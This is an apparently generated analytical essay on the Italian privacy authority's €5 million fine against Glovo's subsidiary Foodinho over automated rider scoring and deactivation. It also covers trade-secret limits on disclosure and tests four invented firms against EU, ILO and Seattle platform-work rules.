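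The second investigation began after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Two days later, his account received an automatic message saying that Glovo had deactivated it for a breach of the terms and conditions. Inspectors visited the company in three rounds between December 2022 and July 2023. They had employees log in and open the live systems in front of them instead of relying on descriptions. Garante Privacy's published decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), reports their findings.

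Each rider had an "excellence score" from 0 to 5 that covered the last 28 days of use. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45%, customer feedback for 33%, work in high-demand hours for 17% and missed check-ins for 5%. A rider who never worked the high-demand hours, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner, could lose up to 0.85 points. The software also rescaled each factor to the range of scores among riders in the same city. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, it converted these to 0 and 5, so a rider with 4.2 got 1.

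The authority concluded that Foodinho's score significantly affected riders, although the company argued that riders freely chose when to work. Foodinho's own booking tables showed that some slots in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so a low score could keep a rider from getting one. The company had also explained that it penalised missed check-ins because they harmed riders who could have booked the slot, which makes sense only if slots run out.

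The company denied making fully automated decisions and submitted an expert report on its employees' manual work. Garante Privacy examined the data behind the report. The experts had found 198 manual changes to scores and slots in a week, across a fleet of thousands, but these did not show that people had originally assigned the scores. For deactivations, the experts had searched only for records that carried an employee's email address, so they could not have found accounts that the system had closed by itself.

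The same files also contradicted what Foodinho had said about refused work. The company had said that it never deactivated riders for turning down work. It had also said that its software listed "many reassignments", meaning orders handed back, as a reason for deactivation, but that it didn't use this reason in Italy. Yet in the data it gave its experts, employees had recorded reassignments as a reason for disconnecting riders. According to training slides, a rider who handed back every order in a slot lost the "guarantee" on it, which the authority took to mean losing the booking. Italian law forbids platforms from reducing people's work because they refuse jobs.

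Inspectors also found that the app and the servers exchanged a "rating", separate from the excellence score, that the company couldn't explain. It was left over from an older version of the app, and the system gave every rider in Italy the same 4.5. A researcher who saw that figure on one phone might reasonably have reported a secret score. Foodinho learned of the rating only through the inspection, so it could not have listed it under a disclosure law.

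Foodinho also disputed the authority's jurisdiction, arguing that its Spanish parent owned and ran the platform. The authority replied that Foodinho signed the riders' contracts, and that both its privacy notice and its agreement with the parent named it as the company responsible for riders' data. Under the directive, such documents would help to show which company in a group provides the service and so must make the disclosure.

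### The penalties and the delays

In its 2024 decision, the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, or about €137 for each of its 36,545 active riders. It also banned the company's facial recognition checks on riders and ordered it to delete the data, check its algorithms regularly for errors, and let riders contest automated decisions before a person. Eurofound (2024) notes that the first fine was for similar breaches. The authority treated that fine as an aggravating factor because the company had made no significant changes since.

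Enforcement was slow. A Milan court annulled the first decision in April 2022, and Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in September 2023, more than four years after the first inspection. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the authority gave Foodinho 90 more days to comply after the second decision. That extended the deadline for deleting the facial data from 30 to 120 days and the deadline for the main changes from 60 to 150 days.

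Campaigners want other countries to use the findings "without having to repeat the investigation", according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. This would save some work, because Glovo's companies share one platform and an authority in Spain or Portugal now knows which functions to look for. But Foodinho told inspectors that some functions operate only in certain countries, so each authority would still have to check the local settings.

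### How far trade secrets limit disclosure

The leading EU case on trade secrets is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the CJEU decided on 27 February 2025. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, which then withheld details of its method as a trade secret. The court held that a firm can't decide for itself whether a trade secret outweighs a person's right of access. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two in each case. National law can't exclude access as a general rule just because it would reveal a trade secret.

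The court said that a complex formula alone would not be a sufficient explanation, but that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a platform could tell a rider that she could have booked Saturday evening if she had missed two fewer check-ins.

The judgment concerns the GDPR's right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so it doesn't automatically remove secrecy exceptions from labour law. In 2023, after Italy had narrowed its disclosure duty, a court in Palermo held that Foodinho still owed unions information, except for anything protected by industrial or commercial secrecy. That exception may limit what the unions receive, but Foodinho couldn't simply cite secrecy to refuse a rider's own request about the score.

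Article 9 of the directive has no exception for trade secrets, and it requires disclosure of only the relative importance of the main factors. A Florence rider would learn a good deal from being told that orders delivered count for nearly half and customer feedback for a third. The Garante published the exact Florence percentages in its decision, which weakens any claim that a rounded summary would reveal too much.

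Article 24(4) of Convention 193 requires governments to take "appropriate measures" to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. It doesn't make secrecy override the duty to inform workers, and telling workers that a system exists and how far it affects them will seldom reveal a secret. Platforms are more likely to cite the article when a country wants to require disclosure of the factors a system uses and their weights. A government could respect both interests by giving inspectors the full details and workers a summary, but the convention doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive.

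### Four invented firms

The verdicts below assume that national law follows the directive and that the country has ratified the convention without excluding any platforms. The law with a size threshold is Seattle's minimum payment ordinance, and the table treats each firm as if it operated there.

| Firm | EU directive | Convention 193 | Seattle ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing app with 3,000 drivers and upfront pay | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
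| Taxi company with 40 cars and bought dispatch software | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Site that ranks 600 cleaners by reviews and handles no payments | Uncertain, leaning towards covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| App that places 900 nurses through 12 agencies | Probably covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

The next table gives the reasons for the verdicts under the directive, and the change that would reverse or settle each one.

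| Firm | Deciding fact | Remaining doubt | Single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing app | Software prices and assigns each trip | Whether drivers can learn what shapes the passenger's fare | Drivers only share the cost of trips they would make anyway: not covered |
| Taxi company | Software tracks the cars and assigns bookings | Whether a court would spare traditional taxi firms | Dispatchers return to radio and the tracking ends: not covered |
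| Cleaner site | The ranking uses a score that the site creates | Whether ranking counts as organising work | Customers book through the site: clearly covered |
| Nurse app | Software ranks individual nurses for each shift | Whether a hospital shift is a "specific task" | Agency staff choose the nurses and the app holds no data on them: probably not covered |

Coverage is easiest to prove for the ride-hailing app, because a driver's phone shows the software offering a price and tracking the car. Evidence from inside the company matters for the details it must disclose, such as what determines the upfront price. Inspectors could have the company recalculate old offers using another driver's record, to see whether pay depends on the driver. Switching to hourly pay wouldn't take the app outside the directive, because it would still match and track drivers. Seattle exempts ride-hailing companies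 of any size, but if this one delivered meals instead, its 3,000 drivers would put it far above the city's threshold.

For the taxi company, the main evidence would be the contract with the software supplier and the settings screen, and a data protection authority could also question the supplier. If the company turned off automatic assignment but kept the tracking, the directive would still cover it, but the convention probably would not. The company is too small for the Seattle ordinance to cover, and the ordinance might not cover it even if it grew, because it also exempts taxi associations.

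Customers of the cleaner site choose from a list, then phone the cleaners and pay them directly. The directive could still cover the site even though it doesn't handle payments. The cleaners' subscription agreements would count as contracts with the site. It is harder to establish whether the site plays a significant role in matching, but an authority could use its logs to find out. For example, they might show that after an update, cleaners who dropped to the second page went from 20 enquiries a month to 4, while the number of searches stayed the same. The firm could still argue that it only displays who is available, but it wouldn't need to score cleaners to do that.

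The case for covering the cleaner site is stronger under the convention, because "facilitates" is a wider word than "organises" and the site's software ranks people. Seattle's ordinance doesn't cover the site, because it doesn't set pay or monitor work, and customers can talk to cleaners before anyone accepts a job. If the site hid phone numbers until a cleaner accepted a job, and at least 250 cleaners worked through it in an average week, all three laws would probably cover it.

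The nurse app and the agencies might each claim that the other chooses the nurses. Inspectors can use the list of intermediaries to find all 12 agencies and compare their records with the app's. If the agencies accepted the app's first-ranked nurse for 970 of 1,000 shifts, their choice would look nominal, but the directive only requires that the ranking support the decision. The remaining doubt is whether the directive covers this kind of work. A nurse who accepts one shift on one ward seems closer to a courier accepting an order than to a cashier on a weekly rota, but a court might disagree.

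If agency staff chose the nurses, the app would only match hospitals with agencies. The convention might still cover it, because its software would decide which agency got each shift and so facilitate the nurses' work. Seattle counts people who contract with the company, but these nurses contract with the agencies. If the app signed all 900 directly, it could pass Seattle's threshold of 250 workers, unless nursing falls under the exemption for services that require a licence to practise medicine.
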